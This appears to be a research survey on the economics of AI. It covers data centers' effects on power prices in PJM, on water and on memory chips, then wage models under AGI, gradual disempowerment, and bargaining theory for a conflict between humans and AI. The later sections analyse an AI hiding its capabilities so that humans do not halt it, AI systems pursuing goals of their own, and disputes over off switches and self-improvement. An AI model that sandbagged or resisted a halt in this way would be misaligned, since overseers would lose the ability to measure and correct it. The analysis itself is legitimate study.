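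A price cap has kept costs down for households. Without it, the December 2025 auction would have cost $3.2 billion more, according to an estimate by PJM's market monitor reported in Utility Dive. Prices reached the cap again in the July auction (Howland, 2026, *PJM capacity prices hit price cap, reserve shortfall grows*). But the cap also weakens the incentive to build power plants, which high prices are supposed to provide. Only 525 megawatts of new or upgraded capacity won a place in the July auction, roughly the output of one medium-sized gas plant. The previous auction had already fallen 6,517 megawatts short of what PJM needed to meet its reliability standard, because demand from data centers surged while supply chains were slow, according to PJM's *2027/2028 BRA Reserve Target Shortfall Report*.

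Data centers also need new power lines and substations. Utility Dive reports that the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, found that PJM's customers will pay $4.4 billion for data-center connections approved in 2024. Regulators decide how to divide such costs. If a $100 million line serves one data center, they could let the utility charge a million customers $100 each or require the data center to pay the full amount.

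Some analysts blame PJM more than its new customers. Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Full of Cold Air*, rebuilt the model that PJM uses to decide how much capacity to buy, and estimated that errors in PJM's version cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. Their newsletter, SemiAnalysis, sells energy forecasts and access to the rebuilt model. Greene and Willey (2026), in *The capacity market crisis is a design problem*, argue that PJM has come to depend too much on short-term prices.

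These criticisms are compatible with the monitor's findings. The monitor asked what the auctions would have cost under the same rules with fewer data centers, while the critics ask what they would have cost under better rules. Both changes could save billions, but the savings overlap, so adding the two estimates would overstate the total.

### Why more demand has lowered bills elsewhere

A new customer can also make electricity cheaper for everyone else, because much of a grid's cost is fixed. Suppose a grid has fixed costs of $100 million a year and sells 1 million MWh, with fuel costing $30 per MWh. The average cost is $130 per MWh. If a data center buys another 250,000 MWh and the grid needs no new equipment, the average falls to $110. If the grid has to spend an extra $25 million a year on plants and lines, the average is $130 again. If it has to spend an extra $50 million, the average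 rises to $150, and other customers pay more unless the data center covers the difference.

The best evidence for lower bills comes from the Electric Power Research Institute, which gets much of its funding from power companies. In *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026) found that between 2015 and 2024, doubling a state's data-center capacity lowered household electricity prices by 3.5 percent. They estimate that the growth in data centers from 2019 to 2024 lowered the average household's price by roughly 6 percent.

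Comparing electricity prices across states could be misleading, because developers may choose places where power is already cheap. Watten and colleagues addressed this problem by using a map of the interstate highways that the US government planned in 1947. Companies later laid fiber-optic cable along those highways, and data centers need fast connections, so states with more planned highway attracted more data centers. The plan should have little other effect on today's electricity prices, except through population and economic activity. The researchers adjusted for both, so their result depends on how well those adjustments worked.

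Other studies mostly agree for the same period. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that from 2019 to 2024, inflation-adjusted electricity prices fell in the states where demand grew most and generally rose where it shrank, according to the American Public Power Association. But *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026), a review by the consultancy E3, describes a Georgia Tech working paper that found electricity prices rose slightly on average in a group of US counties after their first data center arrived.

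The favorable studies and the PJM figures cover different years. Watten and colleagues' data stop in 2024, and the first of the four auctions with large data-center costs did not affect prices until June 2025. Before then, grids had more spare capacity and new supply was fairly cheap. *Retail Electricity Prices* (2026), a set of slides from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and The Brattle Group, gives PJM as an example of why the past may not be a guide to the future. Watten and colleagues also caution that the benefit could weaken if AI sites are larger or if equipment shortages make new plants expensive.

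Rapid growth in electricity demand is hard to meet because power plants and lines take years to build. Without data centers, PJM's market would have tightened slowly, giving suppliers time to respond. Instead, PJM expects its summer peak demand to grow from 156 gigawatts in 2026 to 183 in 2030, according to *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), a report for New Jersey's utility regulator. The report also finds that obstacles outside the market are holding back new plants, so higher prices alone may not get enough of them built.

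The effect on bills also depends on whether the demand arrives and stays. If a utility builds a plant for a data center that never opens, the remaining customers have to cover the plant's fixed costs, and their bills go up instead of down.

AI companies can reduce pressure on the grid by paying for their own power supply. The IEA expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of gas plants at data-center sites by 2030, mostly in the United States, and 20 to 25 gigawatts of batteries in data centers worldwide. But an on-site plant needs 30 to 70 percent more capacity than the data center uses, because it has no grid for backup. It also needs gas turbines, which utilities want too. Turbine orders rose 70 percent in 2025, and demand exceeds supply. A company that brings its own power may therefore leave more electricity for households today while making it slower and more expensive for utilities to build new plants.

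### Water and memory chips

Competition for water is more local than competition for electricity, because moving water long distances is expensive. Google's data center in Mesa, Arizona, has a permit to use 5.5 billion liters a year. Aczel and colleagues calculate that, with 20 liters a day each, roughly 753,000 sub-Saharan Africans could cover their basic needs with this much water. It would supply only about 13,000 average US households, which each use around 300 gallons a day.

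Even much smaller water use can cause a dispute during a drought. In 2021 Microsoft's data centers at Middenmeer, in the Netherlands, used about 84 million liters, under 2 percent of what the Mesa permit allows. That year was very dry, and earlier estimates had put the site's use at 12 to 20 million liters. Local farmers have opposed the site's water use ever since. In Querétaro, the center of Mexico's data-center industry, new data centers are drawing on limited water supplies during a long drought.

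Water bills are a poor guide to how much data centers compete with people for water. Cities and water agencies usually set rates to cover their costs, so a shortage tends to show up first as falling reservoirs or restrictions on use. A data center can help cover the fixed costs of pipes and treatment plants, but that doesn't increase the supply of water. Its effect on neighbors depends mainly on how much water the source can spare in a dry year and whether the site can use recycled water or cool its servers another way.

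People also compete with data centers for memory chips. AI processors use high-bandwidth memory, which is made from stacked chips. In April 2026, the IEA reported that a shortage had developed in recent months, and it expected the shortage to last until at least the end of 2027. The companies that make this memory also make the ordinary memory used in phones and laptops. When they devote more factory capacity to AI, less ordinary memory reaches the market and its price tends to rise.

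AI companies are well placed to outbid other buyers for memory chips. The largest technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025, and the IEA expects them to invest 75 percent more in 2026. Their spending could eventually make memory cheaper by paying for larger and better factories, as demand for computers and phones did earlier. Until those factories open, buyers are competing for a nearly fixed supply. Regulators can divide the cost of electricity between AI companies and everyone else, but no regulator does this for memory.

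### Local opposition and rules about who pays

Roughly 70 percent of Americans oppose having a data center built near them, according to polling that Watten and colleagues cite. People object to the noise, air pollution, water use and prospect of higher bills. Some of these problems would remain even if data centers made electricity cheaper. In Virginia, for example, the owners of the coal-fired Clover Power Station have put off closing it until 2045 as demand from data centers grows.

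Most of the new rules deal with electricity bills. Companies that sign the White House's Ratepayer Protection Pledge promise to build, bring or buy new power supply for their data centers and to pay for the equipment that delivers it (PJM, 2026). PJM's staff have suggested that large customers put up a financial guarantee for the capacity they plan to use, which would discourage developers from requesting power they may never need. Monitoring Analytics wants to go further and hold a separate auction for data centers, so that other customers wouldn't pay for the data centers' capacity.

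PJM is also preparing an emergency rule, which it plans to have in place by the end of 2026. In a power shortage, data centers that haven't supplied their own power would have to switch to backup generators before PJM cuts off homes. The rule would put households first even if data centers were willing to pay more, which is the kind of legal protection that Noah Smith thought people might need.

None of these measures had settled the matter by November 2026. Howland (2026) reported in *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction* that the monitor and state advocates for electricity customers had asked PJM to postpone its December auction until it removed data centers from the forecast. They warned that going ahead could cost consumers billions of dollars unnecessarily.

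PJM was planning a special purchase of 6,800 megawatts for data centers, but after utilities lowered their forecasts, analysts at the investment bank Jefferies thought PJM might need as little as 630 megawatts, according to Howland (2026), in *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*. Households may still have to pay for capacity that PJM bought when its forecasts were higher.

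## Whether humans would still have something to sell

Higher prices for power and land do less harm to people whose incomes rise too. Most people live mainly on wages, so what they can afford depends on what their work is worth. If AI can do all the work people do, the value of human work could rise, level off or fall below the cost of staying alive.

### Why people can be worse at everything and still find work

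A worker has a comparative advantage in a task if they give up less other work to do it than someone else would. Even a worker who is worse at every task can have one. Noah Smith's 2024 essay in Noahpinion gives the example of a venture capitalist who types faster than any secretary but hires one anyway, because typing would take time away from making deals.

Suppose that in an hour an AI can produce 100 units of research or cook 10 meals, while a person can produce 1 unit of research or cook 5 meals. The AI is better at both, but it gives up 10 units of research for every meal it cooks, while the person gives up only a fifth of a unit. If the person cooks for an hour, the AI can spend half an hour less on cooking and produce 50 more units of research. The AI's owner therefore gains by hiring the person at any wage below 50 units an hour, and the person gains from any wage above the 1 unit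 they could produce alone.

Trade is still worthwhile if the AI improves. If it becomes 100 times as good at both tasks, an hour of human cooking saves it only 18 seconds, but it can now produce 50 units of research in that time. Its owner would therefore still offer up to 50 units for that hour of cooking.

Smith's case for well-paid jobs depends on something that limits the amount of AI without also limiting people. Computing power is the obvious candidate, since people can work without it. Readers objected that computing would become too cheap for this to matter. Smith replied that people in a society with more AI are richer and want more from it, so using AI for a minor task always means giving up a more valuable use of it.

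Computing power for the best models is still scarce. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* includes an October 2026 estimate that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents based on frontier models at once. Running around the clock, these agents would work as many hours as roughly 140 to 720 million people with 40-hour weeks, compared with about 3.5 billion workers worldwide. But the same chips could run billions of agents based on efficient open models, and the cost of a given level of AI performance has been falling 13-fold a year.

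### When a worker's upkeep costs more than the work is worth

People need energy and land to stay alive, and an AI's owner might have a more profitable use for both. In the example, an hour of human cooking is worth half an hour of the AI's time. Suppose the energy and land that sustain the person for that hour could run the AI for a full hour instead. The AI could cook the same five meals in the first half hour and produce 50 units of research in the second. An owner who doesn't care about the person gains 50 units by taking the resources away. The owner can do this without force by outbidding the person for the energy and land.

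The owner breaks even if the resources would run the AI for exactly half an hour. In practice the person's position is worse, because someone who works eight hours a day needs food and shelter for all 24, so each hour of work has to cover three hours of upkeep.

Better AI makes this outcome more likely. Once the AI is 100 times as good at both tasks, the owner gains from taking the person's resources if those resources could run the AI for even 19 seconds. The person can still earn 50 units of research an hour, but the food and land they need have become far more valuable in other uses.

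This is the exception behind Smith's fear about energy prices, and it applies if more energy is all it takes to make more computing power. Smith expects governments to step in, perhaps by taxing AI's owners, and doubts that energy is the main constraint. The cost of a chip factory has doubled about every four years while energy prices have changed little, which suggests that something other than energy limits the supply of computing. As long as chips are the bottleneck, taking people's electricity doesn't produce more AI.

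That protection may be temporary. If automated factories could one day make chips as fast as they received energy and materials, people and AI would compete for those inputs.

### Wages when machines can do every task

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models the economy as many small tasks that take different amounts of computing to automate. The economy needs all the tasks, so doing more of one can't fully make up for too little of another. As computing improves, machines can do harder tasks.

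An example with 11 equally important tasks, 10 machines and one worker shows how this affects wages. The worker is as good as a machine at anything a machine can do. When machines can do five of the tasks, each of those gets two machines, and the worker has to divide their time among the other six. Human work is the bottleneck, so it pays well. When machines can do ten tasks, each of those gets one machine, and the last task gets all of the worker's time. The worker is then no scarcer than a machine and earns no more than one. Wages in the model therefore rise at first, then start to fall before machines can do everything.

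What happens in the long run depends on whether there is a hardest human task. If there is, machines eventually reach it and wages collapse. If harder tasks always remain, and automation doesn't reach them too quickly, wages can rise forever. Korinek and Suh simulated four cases:

| Pace of automation | Wages |
|---|---|
| Machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Rise roughly in line with output, at about 2% a year |
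| Machines can do every task within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before the 20 years are up |
| Machines can do every task within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Machines quickly take over many tasks, but some always remain | Collapse, then start growing again after about 9 years |

With full automation, output in the paper's simulations eventually grows 18 percent a year. Wages don't fall to zero, because a worker still earns as much as the machine that could do the job. But under the paper's parameters, that is only about 36 percent of the starting wage. A government could keep wages rising by slowing automation, but it would eventually give up nearly all the output that full automation would have produced.

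*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) assumes that computers can do any kind of work if they have enough computing power, that computing power grows without limit, and that markets are competitive. Under these assumptions, AI takes over all the work that growth depends on, such as producing energy, running supply chains and doing science. People may keep some work that growth doesn't depend on, such as crafts or hospitality. Whatever work they do, they can earn no more than the cost of the computing that would replace them. In the cooking example, the person can earn at most 50 units of research, the amount the AI could produce in the half hour that the person saves it.

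In Restrepo's model, wages can stay high while labor's share of income goes to zero. Suppose replacing each of 100 workers would take $50,000 worth of computing a year, and each worker earns that amount, for a total of $5 million. If the owners of computing power also earn $5 million, workers get half of all income. If computing grows until its owners earn $495 million, each worker still makes $50,000, but workers' share falls to 1 percent. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs up to 10¹⁸ operations a second, or about 10²⁸ for everyone alive. The world's computers might eventually perform 10⁵⁴.

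Restrepo and Smith disagree about how the value of AI's time will change. Smith expects it to rise without limit as society gets richer, which would pull wages up. In Restrepo's model, the value of each unit of computing falls as computing becomes more plentiful, then levels off, and wages level off too.

Restrepo also argues that workers as a group can't end up earning less than before AGI. They could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to. If they earned less than that, moving them into the zone would raise total output, but output in a competitive market is already as high as it can be. Some workers could still earn less, because the argument covers only workers' total earnings.

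The proof assumes that human skill and computing power are the only scarce resources, and it compares wages after AGI with those in an economy that has no computers. Real workers also depend on machines, buildings and land, and people in an AI-free zone would have to bid against AI for them. This is why Korinek and Suh can find that wages fall by almost two thirds. Their workers start with plenty of machines that can't yet replace them, and after full automation they earn only what they would have earned without any machines. Restrepo replies that even if land is scarce, wages and income from land together would rise, but workers who own no land could still be worse off.

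### How scarce land could push wages below subsistence

*AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (Barnett, 2025) uses a standard formula for output, A × Lᵃ × Kᵇ × Wᶜ, where L is labor, K is capital such as factories and roads, W is land, A is the level of technology, and the exponents add up to 1. AI that can do any job counts as extra labor. Each worker's wage is a fixed fraction of output per worker, so wages fall whenever labor grows faster than output.

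For example, let the exponents be 0.6 for labor, 0.3 for capital and 0.1 for land. If AI multiplies labor by 1,000 and nothing else changes, output rises 63-fold and wages fall by 94 percent. If capital also grows 1,000-fold, output rises about 500-fold and wages fall by half. Land rents rise in proportion to output, also about 500-fold, so an hour's wage rents a thousandth as much land as before.

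Better technology could offset this. In the second case, doubling A would bring wages back to where they started, although the worker could still rent only a thousandth as much land. Barnett thinks technology may keep wages up for many years but not forever, because physics limits how productive anything can become. Growth of 1 percent a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Korinek and Suh also find that land and minerals can lower wages. When a tenth of income goes to these fixed resources, wages in their slowest scenario peak after about ten years, even though there are always some tasks left for people.

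Without AI, starvation sets a floor under wages. If pay falls too low, workers die, labor becomes scarcer and pay recovers. AI removes that floor if digital workers cost less to run than a person costs to feed. Barnett guesses that wages have a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years and a two in three chance within a century. These are personal estimates that can't be derived from the formula.

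Barnett says comparative advantage doesn't change this conclusion, because it guarantees that both sides benefit from trade but not that a person can live on what they earn from it. He is still broadly optimistic because he expects people to have income from investments, government and charity.

### What happened to horses

In 1966 the economist Wassily Leontief compared workers' prospects to what had happened to horses. The essay *Learning more from horse employment history* finds that new technology helped horses for a long time before it replaced them. A horse could pull about 50 times as much on a canal as on a road, yet demand for horses held up because people shipped far more goods. Railways put long-distance coaches out of business, and the number running daily between Liverpool and Manchester fell from 29 in early 1830 to one by 1833. But passengers and freight still had to get to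 and from the stations, and the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

This growth ended once engines could replace horses at nearly every task. By 1960 the US horse population was 85 percent below its peak. The price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930, but horses still cost more to keep than they earned. Smith points to the cost of city land for stables and of the time people spent looking after the animals. Horse numbers fell even though horses had a comparative advantage in some tasks throughout.

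The blogger Maxwell Tabarrok argues in *What about the horses* that people are in a better position than horses were when engines replaced them. Engines were better than horses by about the same factor at every job, whereas AI is far better than people at some tasks and only slightly better at others, so people have more room to specialize. People can also use new tools, while horses couldn't drive tractors. And people own the AI and can spend the income from it on things that other people make.

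Commenters disputed the claim about specialization. Engines weren't better than horses in every way, since horses reproduce, find their own food and can follow a road without a driver, but buyers still chose engines. One commenter asked what would happen if an AI that outperformed the best people at everything could run on 10 watts, a tenth of what a human body uses. Another pointed out that raising a new worker takes about 20 years and $300,000, while starting a new AI takes perhaps 20 minutes.

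The stronger objection to the comparison is that people have property and political power. Horses had neither, so their fate depended on whether their owners found them useful or were fond of them. Fondness did help some horses. Many farmers kept their old horses after buying a tractor, and only 6 percent of the horses and mules that disappeared from US farms in 1940 went to federally inspected slaughterhouses.

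### Human company and new kinds of work

Some buyers want a person to do the work even when a machine could do it better. In Mohseni's summary, Sam Altman holds that people's care for one another gives them a lasting advantage over AI. Korinek and Suh call jobs that society reserves for people "nostalgic" and suggest priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. In their model, enough of these jobs would keep wages growing even after machines could do all work.

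Jobs that buyers prefer a person to do could provide a lot of income even from a small share of a much bigger economy. If output grew 100-fold and people spent 1 percent of it on human services, they would be spending as much as the whole economy used to produce. But the money has to belong to buyers who care whether a person does the work. An AI whose only goal is to make paperclips would have no use for a human therapist, so this income depends on people keeping a good part of the world's wealth.

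The preference for people may also weaken. Restrepo asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a superhuman medical system because it lacked a human touch. Korinek and Suh note that human judges may be hard to justify if AI judges prove much fairer. *On comparative advantage and AGI* accepts that people will go on paying for human athletes, entertainers and companions, but adds that nothing guarantees enough of these jobs for everyone who wants one; people still keep horses for entertainment, but far fewer than they once kept for work.

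People might also find new kinds of work to sell. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo argued in 2018 that technology creates new tasks for people as it automates old ones. Nobody worked in digital marketing in 1950, for example, and checking AI-written code is an even newer task. If this process never stopped, people might always have work to sell.

Korinek and Suh answer that new jobs combine old abilities in new ways. A prompt engineer, whose job is to write instructions for AI, decides what output to aim for, writes a prompt, reads the result and judges whether it is good enough. People could do all of those things long before the job existed. Once machines can do each of them, they can also do any new job that combines them. So new tasks protect workers only while machines lack some basic human ability. Similarly, the railways gave horses new work because trains couldn't deliver parcels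 to people's doors.

### Living on property instead of wages

People whose work is worth nothing could still live on what they own. According to Mohseni, the economist Robin Hanson thinks people could live on their property like retirees, as long as everyone, machines included, accepts the same law. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) likewise expect full automation to make most people much better off even if wages collapse, because people also earn investment income. Their company, Mechanize, gives them a commercial interest in automation.

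Even a modest investment could be enough. If total income from capital grows 100-fold, a household that now gets $5,000 a year from its investments would get $500,000, provided its share of the total stays the same. But its share will shrink if it spends its returns while other owners reinvest theirs. At a 20 percent annual return, an owner who reinvests everything has about 95 times as much capital after 25 years, while a household that spends its returns has the same amount as before. An AI that owned property and had an insatiable goal would have strong reason to reinvest, so it could outbid people for land even if they kept their savings.

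That leaves people who own little or nothing. Restrepo suggests paying everyone an income from AI's gains, or treating computing power as a public resource, like land, and sharing out what it earns. If output grew 100-fold, a 1 percent tax on it would give everyone an income equal to today's average. But people would have to keep the tax in place after their work had stopped mattering to the economy, and Barnett warns that they could also lose what they own through expropriation or revolution.

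### How losing economic value could cost people political power

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose influence over society without any AI rebellion or sudden leap in capability. In Mohseni's summary, states, economies and cultures have served human interests partly because they relied on human work and thinking. A government that needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials has to keep enough of them healthy, educated and willing to cooperate. If AI can do their jobs, the government no longer has to. Each company or government may have good reason to replace people with AI, and competition pushes others to follow. People could end up poorer and less powerful without anyone intending it.

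In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) compare this with the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to do worse for their citizens than countries with more varied economies. A government that depends on oil revenue gets little back from spending on schools or clinics. Drago and Laine fear that governments and companies that depend on AI revenue would have equally little reason to invest in people. Most rich countries are still far from depending on such revenue. Corporate taxes supplied only 11.5 percent of government revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, and much of the rest came from what people earned and spent.

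Oil revenue doesn't always lead rulers to neglect their people. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person between 1995 and 2014, and the same autocrats had ruled both since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. Infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog attribute such differences to the threats that rulers think they face. Norway, a democracy, combines oil wealth with a generous welfare state. These cases suggest that people who no longer produce much revenue can still do well if they can vote their rulers out or threaten their hold on power. AI could make rulers harder to threaten by taking over the work of soldiers and police, whose refusal to obey has sometimes brought governments down.

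Retired people are a more hopeful example. They earn little from work, yet they vote in large numbers and defend their pensions successfully. But their pensions come largely from workers who expect to retire themselves. After full automation, the money would come from AI's owners, who would have no such reason to keep paying.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that gradual scenarios assume AI keeps advancing without interruption while people slowly lose power. But people might not stay passive that long. Voters who saw their wages collapse would have a strong reason to tax or restrict AI while they still could, and local opposition to data centers shows that they may act much sooner. They would be less likely to resist if living standards rose while their influence shrank, because they might not want to object until they had little power left to do so.

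The comparison with oil also assumes that people stay in control of AI. Oil has no goals, so the struggle in an oil state is between its rulers and everyone else. If AI systems pursued goals of their own, they could stop depending on rulers and owners, just as those people had stopped depending on everyone else.

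## Why a deal that both sides prefer to fighting can fail

Because war is destructive, humans and AI systems that want the same land and energy could both do better by agreeing to divide them than by fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why countries ever fail to reach such agreements. Goldstein applies Fearon's answers to humans and AGI and argues that the two would be especially likely to fail to agree.

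### How the cost of war leaves room for a deal

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) uses a simple version of Fearon's model. Two sides, A and B, have a total of 1 to divide, and they can either agree on a split or fight. Fighting destroys a share d of the total, and the winner takes the remaining 1 − d. If A's chance of winning is p, fighting is worth p(1 − d) to A and (1 − p)(1 − d) to B on average.

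A does at least as well by accepting any share of p(1 − d) or more as it does by fighting. B can accept any split that leaves it at least (1 − p)(1 − d), so A can receive up to 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d). The range of shares for A that both sides can accept therefore has width d. With p = 0.5 and d = 0.2, A can receive anything from 0.4 to 0.6. If A's chance of winning rises to 0.9, the range moves up to between 0.72 and 0.92 but stays just as wide, so being stronger gets A better terms without giving it a reason to fight.

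This result assumes that neither side likes to gamble. Suppose an AI had no use for less than 70 percent of the resources. If it had an even chance of winning a war, it would rather fight than accept a share between 40 and 60 percent.

Fearon also assumes that the sides can divide what they want. A throne can't be split, but Fearon doubts that this is often the real obstacle, because countries can add money or other issues to a deal. Powell goes further and argues that the two sides could hold a lottery for the throne with the same odds as a war, which would avoid the destruction, though it would be difficult to get the loser to accept the result.

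The model leaves out the cost of keeping the peace, although countries at peace often pay for weapons to deter each other. Powell notes that in 1953 President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely could drive the United States to war. Suppose humans and AI together had to spend a quarter of everything they produced on guarding against each other, and the winner of a war could stop doing so. Peace would leave 0.75 to divide each year and war would leave 0.8, so no split would be better for both sides than fighting. If the two sides could check on each other using few resources, they could spend less on guarding, and this alone would help keep the peace.

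### When both sides expect to win

A deal can also fail because the two sides disagree about who would win. Suppose each puts its own chances at 70 percent. With d = 0.2, each expects to get 0.56 by fighting and won't accept less. Their demands add up to 1.12, more than there is to divide. If both sides are only slightly optimistic, a deal remains possible as long as their estimates add up to no more than 125 percent.

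Goldstein expects humans and AI to disagree about their odds of winning a war because an AI's strength is hard to judge. Scores on multiple-choice tests don't translate into those odds, and there has been no such war to learn from. Some weapons that kill people would not harm machines. Engineers also know little about how a trained system will pursue its goals, especially in situations unlike those it was trained on.

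But uncertainty can make both sides cautious. If humans and AI each put their own chances of winning at 40 percent, each would settle for 0.32, and the range of possible deals would be 0.36 wide instead of 0.2. Goldstein grants that a hard question need not produce disagreement, but gives further reasons to expect disagreement. AIs and humans may draw different conclusions from the same evidence, and people who are used to obedient machines may assume they would win. If humans were certain of winning, no deal would be possible once the AI put its own chances above 25 percent.

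Fearon asks why two sides that disagree don't compare what they know, since both would gain from avoiding a war. One reason is that each can get better terms by exaggerating its strength, so neither has much reason to believe the other. Another is that some strengths are useful only while they are secret. Before their war in 1904, Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly beat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty. Explaining its plans to correct the Russians would have made Japan's plans less likely to work. Similarly, an AI that had found a flaw in a power grid's software couldn't prove it without giving engineers the chance to fix it.

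An AI may also have reason to appear weaker than it is. Mohseni models a case in which humans would halt an AI if they recognized it as highly capable. The AI benefits from hiding its abilities if it loses less by hiding than the value of continuing multiplied by the chance that tests miss the deception. If continuing is worth 100 and tests catch 30 percent of deceptions, the AI will hide its abilities whenever it loses less than 70 by doing so. An AI that cares about people would do the same if it also valued continuing, so hiding is not evidence of bad intentions. Goldstein's proposal to invest in better measurement would help, because tests that caught 95 percent of deceptions would lower the threshold from 70 to 5. Mohseni also advises against basing the decision to halt on capability alone, because that rule gives the AI its reason to hide.

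Two sides can agree about the odds of winning and still go to war if one doesn't know how much the other wants to avoid fighting. Suppose B is certain to accept if A asks for 0.6 of the resources, and 80 percent likely to accept if A asks for 0.75. If fighting is worth 0.4 to A, asking for 0.75 is worth 0.68 on average, so A does better by making the larger demand and accepting a 20 percent risk of war.

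*War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular war broke out is like explaining why a coin landed heads. Goldstein's reasons for expecting disagreement are therefore reasons to think war more likely, but they can't show that it would happen.

Better information doesn't always prevent war, either, so some wars need another explanation. Powell points out that Britain grew more certain of Hitler's aims in 1939 and went to war because it was unwilling to concede as much as he wanted.

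### When one side is about to become much stronger

In a commitment problem, a deal that both sides prefer to fighting fails because one of them can't be trusted to keep it later. This can happen even if both know exactly how strong the other is. Goldstein thinks commitment problems are likely between humans and AI because AI keeps improving.

This example uses invented numbers. There are two periods, each with a total of 1 to divide. Humans would win a war today with probability 0.7, but a war tomorrow with probability only 0.1. War destroys a fifth of the total in the period when it starts and in any later period, and the winner of a war today keeps what is left in both periods.

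Fighting today is worth 0.7 × 0.8 × 2 = 1.12 to humans. If they keep the peace, they can get at most everything today, which is worth 1. Tomorrow the AI can set the terms, and it needs to offer humans only what a war would then be worth to them, which is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.08 to humans, so they fight.

Both sides would be better off with a deal than with war. Fighting today is worth 0.48 to the AI. If it gave humans everything today and 0.2 tomorrow, humans would have 1.2 and the AI 0.8. Even a promise of slightly more than 0.12 tomorrow would be enough to keep the peace. But by tomorrow humans will have no way to make the AI give up more than 0.08, and they know this today. As Fearon points out, the weakening side in such a case attacks because it fears the peace it would later have to accept, not because it expects to be attacked.

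The example depends on humans being sure the shift will come. If they thought they had more than a one in twelve chance of still being as strong tomorrow, waiting would be worth more than fighting.

How large a shift in power must be to cause a war depends on which side gets the future gains from peace. In the example the AI takes all of them, so even a small permanent decline in the weakening side's chance of winning can cause a war if the future is long enough. With seven periods instead of two, a fall from 0.7 to 0.6 would be enough. Powell analyzes a case in which the weakening side keeps those gains. If both sides care about the future almost as much as the present, the weakening side is then better off fighting when its chance of winning drops by more than d/(1 − d) in one period, which is 0.25 when d = 0.2. A fall from 0.7 to 0.1 would therefore lead to war if it happened in a single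 step, but not necessarily if it happened in three steps of 0.2.

The speed of AI progress therefore matters as much as how far it goes. Goldstein gives three reasons to expect AI to gain power. Models improve predictably with more data and computing power, they sometimes acquire abilities suddenly, and they can help build better models. Predictable improvement is the least worrying because it gives the two sides time to adjust their terms. Sudden jumps are the most dangerous if they quickly improve the AI's chance of winning a war. A new hacking ability might do so at once, but an AI that needed robots and factories to win would gain strength only as fast as it could build them.

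Humans might be able to stop the shift without a war. In another of Mohseni's models, they can halt the development of more capable, independent AI and keep the current arrangement, and they do so whenever they expect future terms to be worse. A halt destroys nothing, but it can leave both sides worse off than a deal the AI could be trusted to keep. It also requires people to agree to stop while they still can.

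Sometimes the deal itself would change the balance of power. Goldstein's examples are an AI's right to improve itself and an off switch that humans control. He sees no obvious compromise on self-improvement, because allowing a little of it gives the AI a little more power to demand the rest. Later work by Fearon, which Powell summarizes, offers more hope. If one side can make concessions in small enough steps, and each step changes the odds of victory only slightly, the two sides never fight, because the side losing ground would never do better by fighting than by conceding a little more. So humans and AI might be able to bargain over how much computing power an AI may add each year, but an off switch is harder to divide because it either works or it doesn't.

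The weakening side could also be a country whose rival is about to build superintelligence. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* argues that both of Fearon's causes, and commitment problems in particular, create a significant risk of war before one country builds it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States could convince adversaries that it would not abuse a decisive advantage from AI. If they were confident that it would gain such an advantage and use it against them, reassuring them might take technical breakthroughs. The paper considers it more realistic that they would be unsure, and then weaker assurances could be enough to prevent an attack.

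### How growth could make peace worth waiting for

Abundance can change the result of the two-period example. Suppose peace with AI multiplies tomorrow's total by g, while a human victory over AI means giving up that growth. Peace is then worth 1 + 0.08g to humans and fighting is still worth 1.12, so peace is better if g is more than 1.5. Damon Binder thinks a fully automated economy could double in a year, which would take g past 1.5 within that year.

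But growth helps only if it depends on peace. If humans could defeat a hostile AI and keep its factories and inventions, or replace it with a safer one, growth would also make victory more valuable. The table shows how much this matters when tomorrow's total doubles.

| Assumption | Value to humans of fighting today | Value to humans of peace |
|---|---|---|
| No growth | 1.12 | 1.08 |
| Total doubles only if there is peace | 1.12 | 1.16 |
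| Total doubles with or without peace | 1.68 | 1.16 |
| Total doubles only if there is peace, and humans get 0.7 today instead of 1 | 1.12 | 0.86 |

If the total doubles whether or not they fight, humans have a much stronger reason to fight than with no growth, because they can expect 56 percent of the larger total if they fight today and only 8 percent if they wait. The last row shows that the AI also has to be generous while it is weak. If humans got only 0.7 today, peace would have to multiply tomorrow's total by more than 5.25 for them to prefer it to fighting.

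These figures treat every unit as equally valuable, which probably makes war look too attractive. If tomorrow's total were 20 times today's, 8 percent of it would be 1.6 times today's total. Many people would take that over a gamble with a 30 percent chance of losing everything, even if the gamble were worth more on average.

### Why a war with AI might be hard to limit

Goldstein's third concern is that a war between humans and AI could escalate because the two sides have too little in common. Enemies often limit a war without a formal agreement, for example by stopping at a river or not using nuclear weapons. The economist Thomas Schelling called such stopping points focal points. If several people can win a prize by all naming the same positive number without talking, they tend to choose 1, because each expects the others to choose it.

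Goldstein illustrates this with a game in which each side chooses between limited and total war. If both limit the war, each gets 0.4, and if both wage total war, each gets 0.1. If only one limits it, that side gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. Neither side gains by escalating against an opponent who limits the war, but limiting it is the better choice only if a side thinks the other is more than 50 percent likely to do the same.

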